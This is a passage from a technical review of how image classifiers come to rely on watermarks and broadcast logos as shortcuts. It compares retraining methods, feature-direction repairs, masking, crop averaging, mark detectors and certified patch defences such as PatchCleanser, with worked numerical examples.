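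- Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, keeps the trained features and fits a new last layer to validation images with equal numbers from each group. It needs group labels for those images.

The table compares them with randomising the shortcuts directly. The first test used the bird photographs described earlier, with both the background and a watermark as clues. In the second, only the background was a clue. Average accuracy is measured on the same mixture of images as the training set.

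| Method | Watermark and background, worst group | Background only, worst group | Background only, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 98.0% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 80.6% | 95.8% |
| GroupDRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 96.5% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| Randomising known shortcuts | 98.2% | 94.0% | 97.9% |

Randomising the shortcuts worked best, and in the second test it lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.2 for DFR. It needed no group labels, but it needed software that could replace the background or switch the watermark on and off exactly. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the other methods' settings were not tuned individually. For instance, with a longer first stage of training, JTT has reached 86.7 percent accuracy in the worst group of the second test.

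Retraining only the last layer works if the earlier layers already represent the object. The network in the bird experiment was pretrained on ImageNet and had learned what birds look like, but it gave too much weight to other clues. Refitting its last layer on images with randomised shortcuts gave 95.7 percent accuracy in the worst group. Another network, trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs on images with four strong shortcuts, had learned little about the animals. The same procedure reached only 19.0 percent there, compared with 71.3 percent for retraining the whole network.

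### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

As noted earlier, a network may rely more on one shortcut when training suppresses another. To deal with several shortcuts together, Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed a last-layer ensemble, which combines several final layers. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains the trade-off with a simplified model in which the evidence from each feature adds up:

margin = object + shortcuts that favour the right class - shortcuts that favour a wrong one.

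The strength of each feature is ln(ρ/(1 - ρ)), where ρ is the share of training images in which it agrees with the label. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the object agrees with the label in 80 percent of images, so its strength is 1.39. The example also has three shortcuts, which for illustration can be called the background, a watermark and a border. They agree with the label in 95, 88 and 60 percent of images, so their strengths are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Randomising a shortcut during training reduces its strength to zero.

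| Randomised in training | Margin if only the watermark misleads | Margin if all three mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | -4.0 |
| Background | -0.2 | -1.0 |
| Background and watermark | 1.8 | 1.0 |

At first, the classifier gets images with a misleading watermark right because the background outweighs the watermark. Randomising the background removes its influence, so the classifier gets these images wrong, but the margin for the hardest images still improves at every step. The example also shows that not every shortcut needs treatment, because the classifier gets every group right once the object outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, even though the border still has some influence.

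Results for the bird photographs followed the same pattern. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 percent. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with only the background randomised, 85.8 percent with only the watermark randomised, and 98.2 percent with both randomised.

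One of the four shortcuts in the cat-and-dog experiment was an opaque patch close in size to a broadcast logo. It measured 4 by 4 pixels and covered 1.6 percent of the picture, in the upper left corner of 32 by 32 pixel images. The other shortcuts were a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each of the four agreed with the label in 95 percent of the training images. Randomising the patch almost eliminated its influence on the logits, but accuracy in the worst group rose only from 0.0 to 0.3 percent because the network still relied on the other three shortcuts.

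When the software randomised all four, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9 percent, while accuracy on images that followed the training pattern fell from 99.2 to 73.0 percent. Those images contained the shortcuts that had made the task easy, so the drop isn't a loss of clean accuracy in the usual sense. When only half of the training images received random marks, the figures were 40.3 and 85.7 percent, so the link between mark and class still had a large effect after it was weakened.

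Randomising some shortcuts did not protect the classifier against the others. With eight shortcuts in the images, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images in which only the other four were misleading. The shortcuts were also hard to find by measuring how often changing one changed the prediction (the flip rate), because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test based on flip rates found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the margin found all eight in every run. A classifier could therefore depend strongly on a channel's logo despite a low flip rate if the studio background or a caption points to the same class.

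The theory describes a linear model with independent features, but the paper's simulations and image experiments mostly match it. The paper has a single author, who discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs and run the experiments. Independent replication would make the exact figures more trustworthy.

### Reducing unknown shortcuts

Zhao and colleagues propose MiMu for cases in which nobody knows which shortcuts a dataset contains. The method first trains a vision transformer with an extra penalty for confident wrong answers. It then trains a second transformer of the same design to match the first one's outputs and attention weights, while randomly hiding 10 to 20 percent of the attention positions. This is meant to stop the network from concentrating on one region.

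In the test with nine classes, accuracy on images with another class's watermark rose from 73.6 to 80.4 percent, while accuracy on images that followed the training pattern fell from 98.0 to 97.8 percent. The first stage alone reached 80.7 percent on images with another class's watermark, so the second stage was not necessary for that gain. The second stage helped when both the watermark and the background were misleading.

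Much of the improvement seems to come from better recognition in general. Test images with random backgrounds show this, because the researchers tested them both with and without misleading watermarks:

| | Random background | Random background and misleading watermark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1% | 74.2% | 2.9 points |
| MiMu | 80.2% | 78.7% | 1.5 points |

MiMu roughly halved the damage from the watermark, but it also raised accuracy by 3.1 points on images without one. A second test used 200 classes, each with its own web address as a watermark. On artworks and other unusual depictions, a misleading address lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points with ordinary training and 0.4 with MiMu. The transformer had evidently learned little from the addresses even with ordinary training, so this test can't show much about whether MiMu teaches a model to ignore them.

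### Whether the form of pretraining helps

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* tested on chest X-rays whether learning from radiologists' reports makes a network less dependent on marks than learning from labels does. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on five diagnostic labels and another, as in CLIP, to match X-rays with their reports. Both networks trained on images with symbols that usually indicated the diagnosis. The researchers then trained both further on labelled X-rays without symbols, using 1 percent of a second collection.

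They used AUC to measure how well the network ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the network ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

| Network | No symbols | Symbols match the finding | Symbols mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
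| Trained on reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Both networks learned the shortcut. The network trained on reports depended on it somewhat less at first, and further training on unmarked images then greatly reduced that dependence. The same further training hardly changed how the label-trained network responded to misleading symbols, because images without symbols did little to correct its reliance on them.

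Part of this contrast may arise because the network trained on reports received a new last layer before the further training, while the other network kept the layer that had learned to turn symbols into diagnoses. Giving both networks a new last layer would have been a fairer test of pretraining.

Among networks that never saw symbols in training, and so had no shortcut to avoid, the one trained on reports did worse than the one trained on labels. After further training, their AUCs on unmarked X-rays were 0.812 and 0.867, respectively. Small differences are uncertain with only 234 test images, but this gap does not support the paper's description of the report-trained network as comparable or slightly better.

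## Can a trained classifier be repaired without full retraining?

Retraining a classifier requires suitable images and can take a lot of computing time. A less demanding repair is to find the part of the trained network's internal features that responds to the mark, then remove that part or hold it constant. In published tests, such repairs recovered some of the accuracy lost to a mark, usually with little harm to results on clean images. The tests covered visible watermarks, misleading words, and objects in the scene such as sticking plasters, but not broadcast logos.

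### Removing one direction

Let h be the list of features that one layer computes for an image. Adding a logo changes h, and if the change is similar for every image, it follows roughly one direction in the space of features. The owner of the classifier can estimate this direction as follows:

1. Paste the logo onto a set of clean images and record the features of both versions of each image.
2. Subtract the clean features from the marked ones and average the differences.
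3. Divide the average difference by its length, which gives a direction v of length 1.
4. Average the features of the clean images, which gives m.

An extra step after the layer then replaces h with

h' = h - (v·(h - m))v.

The dot product v·(h - m) measures how far the image lies from the clean average along v. Subtracting that distance moves the image to the average in that direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The network's weights stay the same, and the later layers use h' instead of h.

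Suppose a layer has two features, the first for the logo and the second for dogs. Clean images average m = (1, 4) and marked ones average (5, 4), so v = (1, 0). A dog photo has features (1, 9) without the logo and (5, 9) with it. For the marked version, v·(h - m) is 4, so the correction subtracts 4v and returns the features to (1, 9).

### When the logo and the object share features

The correction can also delete real information. Suppose the dog feature also responds to the logo's curved lines, so the logo moves the average from (1, 4) to (5, 7). The difference is (4, 3), its length is 5, and v is (0.8, 0.6). The clean dog photograph at (1, 9) has no logo, but it now lies 3 units from the average along v, so the correction changes it to (-1.4, 7.2). If the classifier needs a dog feature of at least 8 to answer "dog", it now misses the dog.

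The marked version of the photograph, at (5, 12), also becomes (-1.4, 7.2). The classifier therefore gives the same wrong answer with and without the logo. A repair can bring the flip rate to zero and still reduce clean accuracy, so a tester has to measure both.

For a useful feature with direction u, also of length 1, the correction deletes a share (u·v)² of the information along u, which is 0.6², or 36 percent, in the example. Chance overlap is rarely a problem, because two random directions in a layer with 512 features give an average share of 0.2 percent. Overlap is more serious if the logo resembles the object, or if the images used to estimate v have something in common besides the mark.

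Anders and colleagues ran into the second problem with ImageNet's "stole" class. The photographs with rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole, so the estimated direction captured the stole as well as the corners. Pasting a mark onto clean images avoids this, because the two versions of each image differ only in the mark.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that a single direction cannot do everything. The *encoding direction* s is the direction in which a concept, here the logo, changes the features. The *decoding direction* w is used to measure how much of the concept is present. In their model, the features of an image region are as + bd, where a is the strength of the concept and bd is unrelated variation. If w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, then w·h equals a, whatever else the region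 shows. On this model, the correction becomes

h' = h - (w·(h - m))s.

In the example, s is (0.8, 0.6). If dogs change only the second feature, w is (1.25, 0), which gives that feature no weight. The correction then restores the marked photograph exactly and leaves the clean one unchanged.

| Correction | Dog without logo | Dog with logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 9) | (5, 12) |
| Average difference, v = (0.8, 0.6) | (-1.4, 7.2) | (-1.4, 7.2) |
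| Logo detector, v = (1, 0) | (1, 9) | (1, 12) |
| Separate s and w | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |

The third row shows what can happen when v comes from a linear classifier trained to detect the logo. This classifier would rely mainly on the first feature, because the second varies widely between images. It detects the logo well, but removing the component along v leaves the dog feature 3 units too high.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions from unlabelled images. Their method groups the features of image regions and uses the network's own weights to favour directions that influence its predictions. To estimate s, it divides each feature's covariance with the reading from w by the variance of that reading. This gives how much the feature tends to rise when the reading rises by 1. They used the pairs of directions to correct a flawed model in a toy setting, which is only weak evidence that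 the method would work on a real logo.

### Class artifact compensation

Anders and colleagues developed two repairs, together called *class artifact compensation*. The projective version uses the single-direction formula above and takes v from a linear classifier that separates images with the mark from images without it. The augmentative version adds the mark to images of all classes, or adds its direction to their features, and continues training so that the mark stops indicating one class.

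*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains why only the augmentative version needs further training. The augmentative version makes images look marked to the network, and a network that has learned the shortcut misclassifies marked images from other classes. The projective version makes images look unmarked, and the network already classifies unmarked images correctly.

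The augmentative version worked well on the coloured digits described earlier. After further training with the misleading colour in all classes, the networks did almost as well when every test image was coloured as on ordinary test images.

The results on photographs were mixed. Anders and colleagues trained VGG16 for ten more passes over 100 ImageNet classes, with one of several marks added to some of the images. They gave a comparison copy the same training without added marks. The repaired network was clearly more accurate than the comparison network when every test image had the Chinese carton watermark. When every test image had a jigsaw cutting pattern, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50 percent. The repairs did not visibly reduce accuracy on the original test images.

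Two of the marks were watermarks near a corner, which makes them more like broadcast logos. The one in the lower left came from photographs of garbage trucks, and the other, a small Alibaba watermark in the lower right, came from photographs of cartons. Both did little harm even to the comparison network, and the repair brought little or no improvement. The researchers suggest that cropping often removed the Alibaba watermark during training, so the network may never have learned to rely on it. Owners should therefore check that a logo causes enough errors to justify a repair before attempting one.

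The projective version produced the following average probabilities for a classifier of skin lesions and a classifier of faces. Coloured plasters often appear beside harmless moles in the skin images, and shirt collars mostly appear on men in the face collection. The plasters and collars are part of the scene, not overlays.

| Average probability | Original features | Direction added | After correction |
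|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Skin: "melanocytic nevus" (mole) | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Faces: "male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The near-perfect recovery on skin images does not show that v represents only plasters. The researchers added v to the network's features and then subtracted the same v, so the test shows only that the network is sensitive to v and that the subtraction works.

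The correction overshot on faces, lowering the average probability of "male" to 0.40 instead of returning it to 0.51. The direction had apparently also captured other features common in the photographs of men with collars, such as uncovered ears. The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 94 percent after the repair.

A more independent test added colour to the digit images themselves. The projective correction helped on average, but the results varied greatly between digits. Removing a random direction instead of v lowered accuracy considerably, so the benefit depended on finding a meaningful direction.

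Anders and colleagues also found that they could remove features more precisely at an early layer if the features were simple and always occupied the same pixels, such as a grey border. Features that vary in position and appearance, such as mannequin heads, were easier to isolate at a later layer. A broadcast logo in a fixed corner resembles the border more, so an early layer would be a sensible place to start.

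### Leaving out sensitive features

*Mark My Words* tries a simpler repair for networks being adapted to a new task. The researchers used DenseNet-161, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet that represents each image with 2,204 features. They ranked the features by how well each one separated images with Chinese watermarks from images without them. They then trained a new last layer, without the most sensitive features, on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes.

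Leaving out 0.5 percent of the features, about 11 of them, made the new class scores significantly less sensitive to the watermarks. Leaving out up to 10 percent, or about 220, did not significantly affect accuracy, evidently because the network had enough other features to recognise the objects.

Removing a feature is like removing a direction v that is 1 for that feature and 0 for all others, except that the new last layer trains without the removed features and can learn to rely on the rest. Deleting the same features from a finished classifier without retraining its last layer might do more damage.

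The study measured only how well the class scores separated marked from unmarked images, so it doesn't show how many wrong predictions the repair would prevent.

### Subtracting the watermark's share of the carton score

Chormai and colleagues repaired VGG16's "carton" class without training or pasting in any marks. Their method divides the feature space at a middle layer of the network into four mutually perpendicular sets of directions, called *subspaces*. It chooses them so that each captures a different part of the evidence for "carton". Relevance propagation then assigns each subspace a share of the carton logit.

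A person inspects a few attribution maps for each of the four subspaces and picks out any subspace whose maps highlight the watermark. One subspace met this criterion, and its relevance distinguished watermarked from unmarked images with an AUC of 0.909 on 100 carton images, 42 of them watermarked. The best group found by SpRAy, the method of grouping attribution maps described earlier, reached 0.842.

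The repair lowers the carton logit by the amount by which the watermark subspace's relevance exceeds its average on carton training images:

new logit = old logit - max(0, R - average R).

If the subspace contributes 6 to a logit of 12 and its average contribution is 2, subtracting the excess of 4 gives a new logit of 8. Subtracting only the excess makes sense because the subspace also contains some legitimate evidence.

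To test this, the researchers used cartons and the four classes VGG16 most often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. They added a half-opaque Chinese watermark to a quarter of the non-carton images.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no added marks | about 82% |
| Original | a quarter of non-carton images marked | about 76% |
| Watermark subspace subtracted | the same | about 80% |
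| Last layer retrained on marked images | the same | about 81% |

The five classes have only 250 validation images in total. With watermarks added, the original network classified about 15 fewer of them correctly. Subtracting the subspace recovered 9 of those and retraining the last layer recovered 12, so the two repairs differ by only three images. On images without added marks, the repaired network did as well as the original.

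This repair adjusts only the logit for "carton", so it leaves any false evidence for other classes, such as "safe", which *Mark My Words* also found to be sensitive to Chinese text. Subtracting relevance can also overcorrect, because relevance is sometimes larger than a mark's actual effect, as in the earlier example of a unit with a capped output.

### Steering image-text models away from words

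*Activation steering* changes a model's features as it runs to influence its answer. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make CLIP models ignore misleading words in images. The method restricts the change to the network connections that carry the word's influence, which is meant to leave other processing alone.

To find these connections, the method runs the model on two versions of an image, one with the relevant content and one without. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the other version. If this hardly changes the tracked logit difference, the method drops the connection. The remaining connections form a *circuit*.

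For each part of the circuit, the researchers then scale the features of attacked and clean images to length 1 and average the differences. The result is a direction v for every patch of the image. When the model classifies a new image, the software changes each patch's features to

h' = h - α max(0, c)v, where c = (h·v)/(v·v).

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The basic formula pulls features towards the clean average from either side, whereas this one acts only when they point towards the misleading text. Its reference point is zero rather than the clean average, so it can still alter a clean image's features if they point the same way.

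Żukowska and colleagues report that steering these circuits can defend CLIP against misleading text. Because each patch has its own direction, a correction learned from text in one part of the image may not work for text in another. This would matter less for a channel logo that never moves. However, the attacks used words meant to change the model's answer, and most logos are not meant to do that.

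*SwordBench* focuses on the side effects of steering. The "orthogonality" in its full title means that correcting one feature should leave unrelated features alone. The watermark task suits direction removal well because the software creates marked and unmarked versions of each image as needed. The test compares accuracy on the two versions, and a repair should close the gap without lowering accuracy on the unmarked images.

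With only 500 test images, the task can reveal large side effects but not rare ones. DINOv2 lost no accuracy to the two object-word pairs described earlier, so steering could only do harm on those pairs.

### What each repair needs and whether it carries over to other marks

These repairs have different requirements, but all of them need access to the network's internal features, so someone who can only send images to a classifier over the internet cannot use them.

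| Repair | Images needed | Labels needed | Further training | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projective compensation | with and without the mark | which images have the mark | none | colours, plasters, collars and other features |
| Augmentative compensation | with and without the mark | classes, and which images have the mark | later layers or whole network | colours, watermarks, patterns |
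| Leaving out features | clean images with text pasted on | classes of the new task | new last layer | Chinese text |
| Subtracting a subspace | training images of the affected class | none, but a person picks the subspace | none | Chinese watermarks |
| Encoding and decoding directions | ordinary images | none to find the directions | none of the network itself | toy setting |
| Steering a circuit | pairs with and without the text | classes | none | misleading words |

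There is little evidence that a correction for one mark works on another. *Mark My Words* left out features sensitive to Chinese text and tested the result on Chinese text. Chormai and colleagues tested their repair with watermarks taken from carton photographs, the same source they had used to learn the subspace.

Anders and colleagues found that a correction learned from one class may not work for the same feature in another. They learned the direction for shirt collars from photographs of men. In photographs of women, the correction did not reliably reduce the influence of collars, and in one case it suppressed a pearl necklace instead.

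The geometry also suggests that a correction for one logo will have a limited effect on others. Suppose two logos shift the features in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Removing the first direction still leaves √(1 - 0.9²), or 44 percent, of the second logo's shift. With a similarity of 0.5, 87 percent remains. A classifier's owner can compute these similarities before relying on one correction for several logos. The owner can also remove more than one direction, though each removal risks deleting more useful information.

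A broadcaster can estimate v without any class labels by pasting its logo onto its own clean frames. A semi-transparent logo may not shift the features in a single direction, because its effect varies with the background, so the frames should include dark studios, bright skies and sports fields. They should also include the greyed or anniversary versions of the logo. The broadcaster can then test the repair on new frames by comparing the flip rate and clean accuracy before and after.

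## Can the mark be neutralised when the image is classified?

A user without access to a network's internal features can still alter the image before classifying it, or classify several altered copies. The simplest method is to cover a known logo position, while the most demanding can prove that no mark of a given size would change the classification. Published tests have used brand logos chosen to mislead the classifier, emoji, stock-agency watermarks and adversarial patches, but not real broadcast logos.

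### Covering a known position

A broadcaster that knows where its logo sits can mask it by painting the same grey rectangle over that spot in every image, whether or not the logo is there. If the rectangle covers every pixel that the logo changes, the classifier receives the same input with and without the logo, so the flip rate for that logo is zero. The same is true of any version of the logo that fits under the rectangle, such as a greyed or anniversary one. Resizing and compression smear a logo's edges over neighbouring pixels, so on real frames the rectangle needs a small margin.

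Covering the logo with a rectangle hides part of the picture. In the running example, a 48 by 48 pixel square in the upper left corner covers the logo and hides 4.6 percent of the image. Cropping the logo away removes far more, because the largest square that avoids it measures 176 by 176 pixels and keeps only 62 percent of the image. But cropping does not add a new shape to the image, as the rectangle does. A vision transformer can also avoid the new shape by leaving out the nine patches that the square covers.

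The effect of a mask on accuracy depends on what it covers. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, placed a square covering about 8 percent of the image at 36 positions over traffic signs. When the square was at the border, a small convolutional network misclassified about 3 percent of the signs. At the four central positions, where the square hid the symbol, the error rose to between 50 and 59 percent. Broadcast logos sit near the border, so masking them should usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

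If the logo may be in any corner, covering all four with such squares hides 18 percent of the image. A service that accepts uploads from strangers cannot assume that the mark is in a corner, so it needs one of the remedies below.

### Averaging over several crops

*Ten-crop averaging* classifies five crops of an image (the four corners and the centre) and their mirror images, then averages the ten sets of logits. The idea is that a small mark is missing from some of the crops, and the number it is missing from depends on the crop size.

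Suppose a mark occupies pixels 8 to 48 from both the left and top edges of a 256 by 256 image. The upper right crop of 224 pixels begins 32 pixels from the left edge, so it contains 16 of the mark's 40 columns, or 40 percent of the mark. The same calculation for the other crops gives:

| Crop | Share of the mark in a 224-pixel crop | Share of the mark in a 128-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 100% | 100% |
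| Upper right | 40% | 0% |
| Lower left | 40% | 0% |
| Lower right | 16% | 0% |
| Centre | 64% | 0% |
| Average | 52% | 20% |

Mirroring doesn't change these shares, though it does reverse any letters.

The fall from 52 to 20 percent overstates the benefit of small crops, because the mark fills 9.8 percent of a 128-pixel crop but 3.2 percent of a 224-pixel crop. Averaged over the five crops, the mark occupies about 2.0 percent of the classifier's input with small crops and 1.7 percent with large ones. Small crops confine the mark to one crop out of five. If the four unmarked crops each favour the right class by a margin of 3, the marked crop has to favour a wrong class by more than 12 to change the averaged prediction. A majority vote would be safer still, because one crop cannot change the result when the other four agree, however extreme its logits are.

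Small crops may also miss the object. A 100-by-100-pixel object in the middle of the image appears whole in all five large crops. With 128-pixel crops, it appears whole only in the centre crop, and each corner crop contains a quarter of it. The margins in the corner crops will often be well below 3, which makes the average easier to overturn.

Ten-crop averaging can bring a logo back into the classifier's input for television frames, because the corner crops include the corner logo that a single centre crop removes. For example, a 1920 by 1080 frame might have a 150 by 100 logo at the EBU's margins. When software shrinks the frame to a height of 256 pixels and takes five 224-pixel crops, one crop contains the whole logo and another contains about a fifth of it. Averaging therefore makes sense for systems that use the whole frame, but not for those that already crop to the centre.

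*SLANT* tested two remedies on image-text models, using logos it had selected for their harmful effect. One was ten-crop averaging. The other was masking, which used OWLv2, a detector that finds objects from a written description, and covered each detected logo with a black box. Neither needed any training, and both recovered part of the lost accuracy, but a large gap remained in some cases.

The better remedy depended on the task. Cropping was generally more effective on ImageNet photographs. Masking was more effective on hateful memes, because cropping removed words needed to understand the meme and lowered the share of hateful memes detected even when no logo was present. On faces, the two were about equally effective for CLIP, although cropping worked much better for the adjective "selfish" and masking for "arrogant". For LLaVA, the assistant built on CLIP, cropping was better. A classifier's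 owner would therefore have to test both remedies on their own task.

### Finding marks in unknown places

Detecting marks makes it possible to cover only the marked parts of images. Qu and Chan, in *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images* (2021), trained a network to label each pixel as either photograph or something drawn on it with software, such as a sticker, text, a line or a logo. They wanted to help social media companies find forbidden images that people had altered to get past automatic filters.

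To motivate their work, Qu and Chan added random graphics to ImageNet photographs, covering less than 4 percent of each image. Accuracy fell from 76.9 to 54.6 percent for ResNet-101 and from 72.1 to 41.8 percent for MobileNetV3-Large, a network designed for phones. These losses are large for graphics that were not selected for their effect, whereas random logos had only a small effect in *SLANT*. Qu and Chan call the test a toy example and give few details. The graphics could have covered part of the object, unlike a logo in a corner.

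To create training data, Qu and Chan pasted emoji onto photographs and adjusted the brightness, contrast and colour so that some blended into their surroundings. In 100 images from social media, added graphics covered about 0.1 to 25 percent of the picture, so they used a similar range of sizes for the emoji. Small marks make training difficult because a network that labels every pixel "photograph" is right about almost every pixel. Qu and Chan therefore gave the pixels of a mark more weight. With their formula, each pixel of the logo in the running example would count about 30 times as much as a background pixel.

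The detector consists of several small networks that examine the image from coarse to fine resolution. A pixel counts as part of a mark only if every network accepts it. If each of three networks wrongly accepts 40 percent of certain background pixels, and their errors are independent, only 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, pass all three. But a mark's pixel is also lost if any one network misses it. If each network finds 95 percent of a mark's pixels, again with independent errors, all three find only about 86 percent, so each one has to be very sensitive.

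Masking a logo still leaves some errors, both from logos the detector misses and from the masks themselves. In the earlier example, a logo caused errors on 60 of 800 images, and a grey box in its place caused 15. If a detector finds the logo on 90 percent of the images and covers it with such a box, missed logos cause about 6 errors and the boxes about 14, so the total falls from 60 to about 20. A perfect detector would still leave 15 errors, unless the software can restore what was under the logo.

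False alarms matter most when few images have an overlay. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 correctly classified images carry the logo, which would cause about 38 errors. The same detector and box would reduce these to about 12. If the detector also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 9,500 images, it covers something on 475 of them. The result depends on what it covers:

| False alarms on | Answers changed by the box | Total errors |
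|---|---|---|
| Unimportant areas | 2% | about 22 |
| Signs, badges and labels that help to identify the object | 10% | about 60 |

In the second case, the remedy does more harm than the logo.

Such false alarms are likely when the scene itself contains logos. A detector set to find "a logo" can also flag the badge on a footballer's shirt or the apple on an iPod, and covering the apple removes good evidence for the class "iPod". Qu and Chan's detector looks for signs of drawing software instead, which fits the definition of an overlay better, but a flat, brightly printed sign could still resemble a pasted graphic. Tests of a detector should therefore include photographs with real signs, packaging and sports advertising but no overlays, and count how often masking changes the classifier's prediction.

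### Detectors and unfamiliar marks

A detector can also fail because a mark looks different from those in its training data. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested this with ten adversarial patches on photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another large image collection. Their detectors decide only whether an image contains a patch, not where it is. Each was trained on clean images and images with a single patch.

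| Detector | Patches tested | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 features with AdaBoost | same patch as in training | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Vision transformer features with a classifier trained by SGD | the nine other patches | 79.9% | 76.9% |

AdaBoost combines many simple decision rules, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) fits a classifier in small steps. The combination that was nearly perfect on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such near-perfect scores can create a false sense of security.

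An accuracy of 80 percent would be poor in an archive where few images have a mark. If 50 of 1,000 images are marked and the detector is wrong on a fifth of both kinds, it finds 40 marked images and raises 190 false alarms, so only 17 percent of its alarms are correct. However, training on a single patch is a severe test, and a detector trained on hundreds of real logos might do much better on new logos. Adversarial patches look quite different from channel logos, so the exact figures don't apply to logos.

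The patches, which were computed against three older convolutional networks, did little damage to some networks. They lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 82.7 to 60.9 percent, but that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only from 85.1 to 82.7 percent. An unreliable detector could easily lower such a transformer's accuracy more than the patches do.

### Subtracting a known mark

Masking discards the pixels under a semi-transparent logo, although they still contain information about the scene. If the logo L, its shape M and its opacity a are known, solving the blending formula for the original image gives

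x = (x' - aML) / (1 - aM).

In the earlier example, a white logo at half opacity raised a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.6. The formula gives (0.6 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2, the original value. But dividing by 1 - a enlarges any error in the pixel. At half opacity, rounding and compression errors double, and at 90 percent opacity they grow tenfold. An opaque logo has a = 1, so the formula would divide by zero and nothing of the original can be recovered.

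A broadcaster can take L, M and a from its own graphics files. Someone without the files can estimate them from many images that have the same mark in the same place, because averaging the images blurs out the varying photographs but keeps the mark. Suppose that, across the collection, pixels outside the mark have a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, while a point inside the mark has a mean of 0.725 and a standard deviation of 0.125. Blending multiplies the standard deviation by 1 - a, so a must be 0.5. The mark then contributes 0.725 - 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.5 to the mean. This contribution equals a × L, so L is 1, or white.

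This simplified calculation uses two statistics per pixel and assumes that the photographs are, on average, equally bright inside and outside the mark. Dekel and colleagues used a more elaborate method on collections from four stock agencies, with between 285 and 4,086 images each, and removed the watermarks without user input. Collection size matters because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. With a standard deviation of 0.25, this error is about 0.015 for 285 unrelated images and 0.004 for 4,086. Successive television frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one programme reduce the error far less than a thousand from different programmes.

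Dekel and colleagues also made two collections of 1,000 images in which the watermark's position varied. A user had to draw a rough box around the mark in one image, and the rest of the process was automatic. Varying a logo's position therefore gives only limited protection against removal, and small changes in position need not prevent someone from subtracting the mark before classifying the images.

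### Filling in, and the traces it leaves

Software cannot recover what was behind an opaque mark, so it can only fill the area with an estimate. Inpainting methods either extend the surrounding colours and textures or use a neural network to generate plausible content. The result may look better to a person than a grey box but still mislead a classifier, because a blurred area can weaken the evidence for an object and a generated one can contain a detail that was never there.

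Traces of the repair can also become a new shortcut. If a training archive contains repaired frames from a sports channel and untouched frames from other sources, a smooth patch in the upper right corner predicts sport just as the logo did. The risk is realistic, since the PASCAL VOC network described earlier had learned to use software-generated strips of repeated border pixels as evidence for aeroplanes. Repairing the same area in every training image would largely prevent this.

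Checking whether a repair restores the classifier's original answer requires comparing its predictions on four versions of each image: the clean original, the marked image, the repaired image, and the clean original with the same area filled in. The repaired image's similarity to the original, a common measure of removal quality, doesn't show whether the answer has been restored. The fourth version shows the damage done by the filling itself. Suppose a logo changes 60 of 800 correct answers and the repair restores 50 of them. If filling in the clean images changes 20 answers, a broadcaster that repairs every frame, with or without the logo, could lose much of the benefit.

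### Proving that no mark can change the answer

A *certified patch defence* can prove that no mark up to a stated size changes the prediction for a given image. If the mark's position is known, masking that position gives such a proof. A proof is harder to obtain when the mark could be anywhere.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this with two rounds of masking, which work with any classifier. The method uses a set of square masks, usually 36 in a 6 by 6 grid, that are large enough for at least one of them to cover the whole mark wherever it lies. It classifies an image as follows:

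1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the method still returns the right label after somebody adds a mark, whatever the mark looks like. At least one mask covers the mark completely, and the copy with that mask gets the right label, so the 36 copies can never agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second step, because one of the second masks covers the mark and brings back the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy whose mask covers the mark passes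 the second step, since any second mask then falls on an image without a visible mark. If the right label is in the majority, the method returns it in the third step.

Proving this for one image takes a prediction for every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that makes 666 predictions, of which 630 (36 × 35/2) are for pairs of different masks and 36 are for pairs in which both masks are the same. Classifying an image without a proof takes only 36 predictions if the first-round predictions agree.

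The masks have to be considerably larger than the mark. For an image n pixels wide, a mark p pixels wide and k masks along each side, Xiang and colleagues move the mask in steps of s and give it a width of m:

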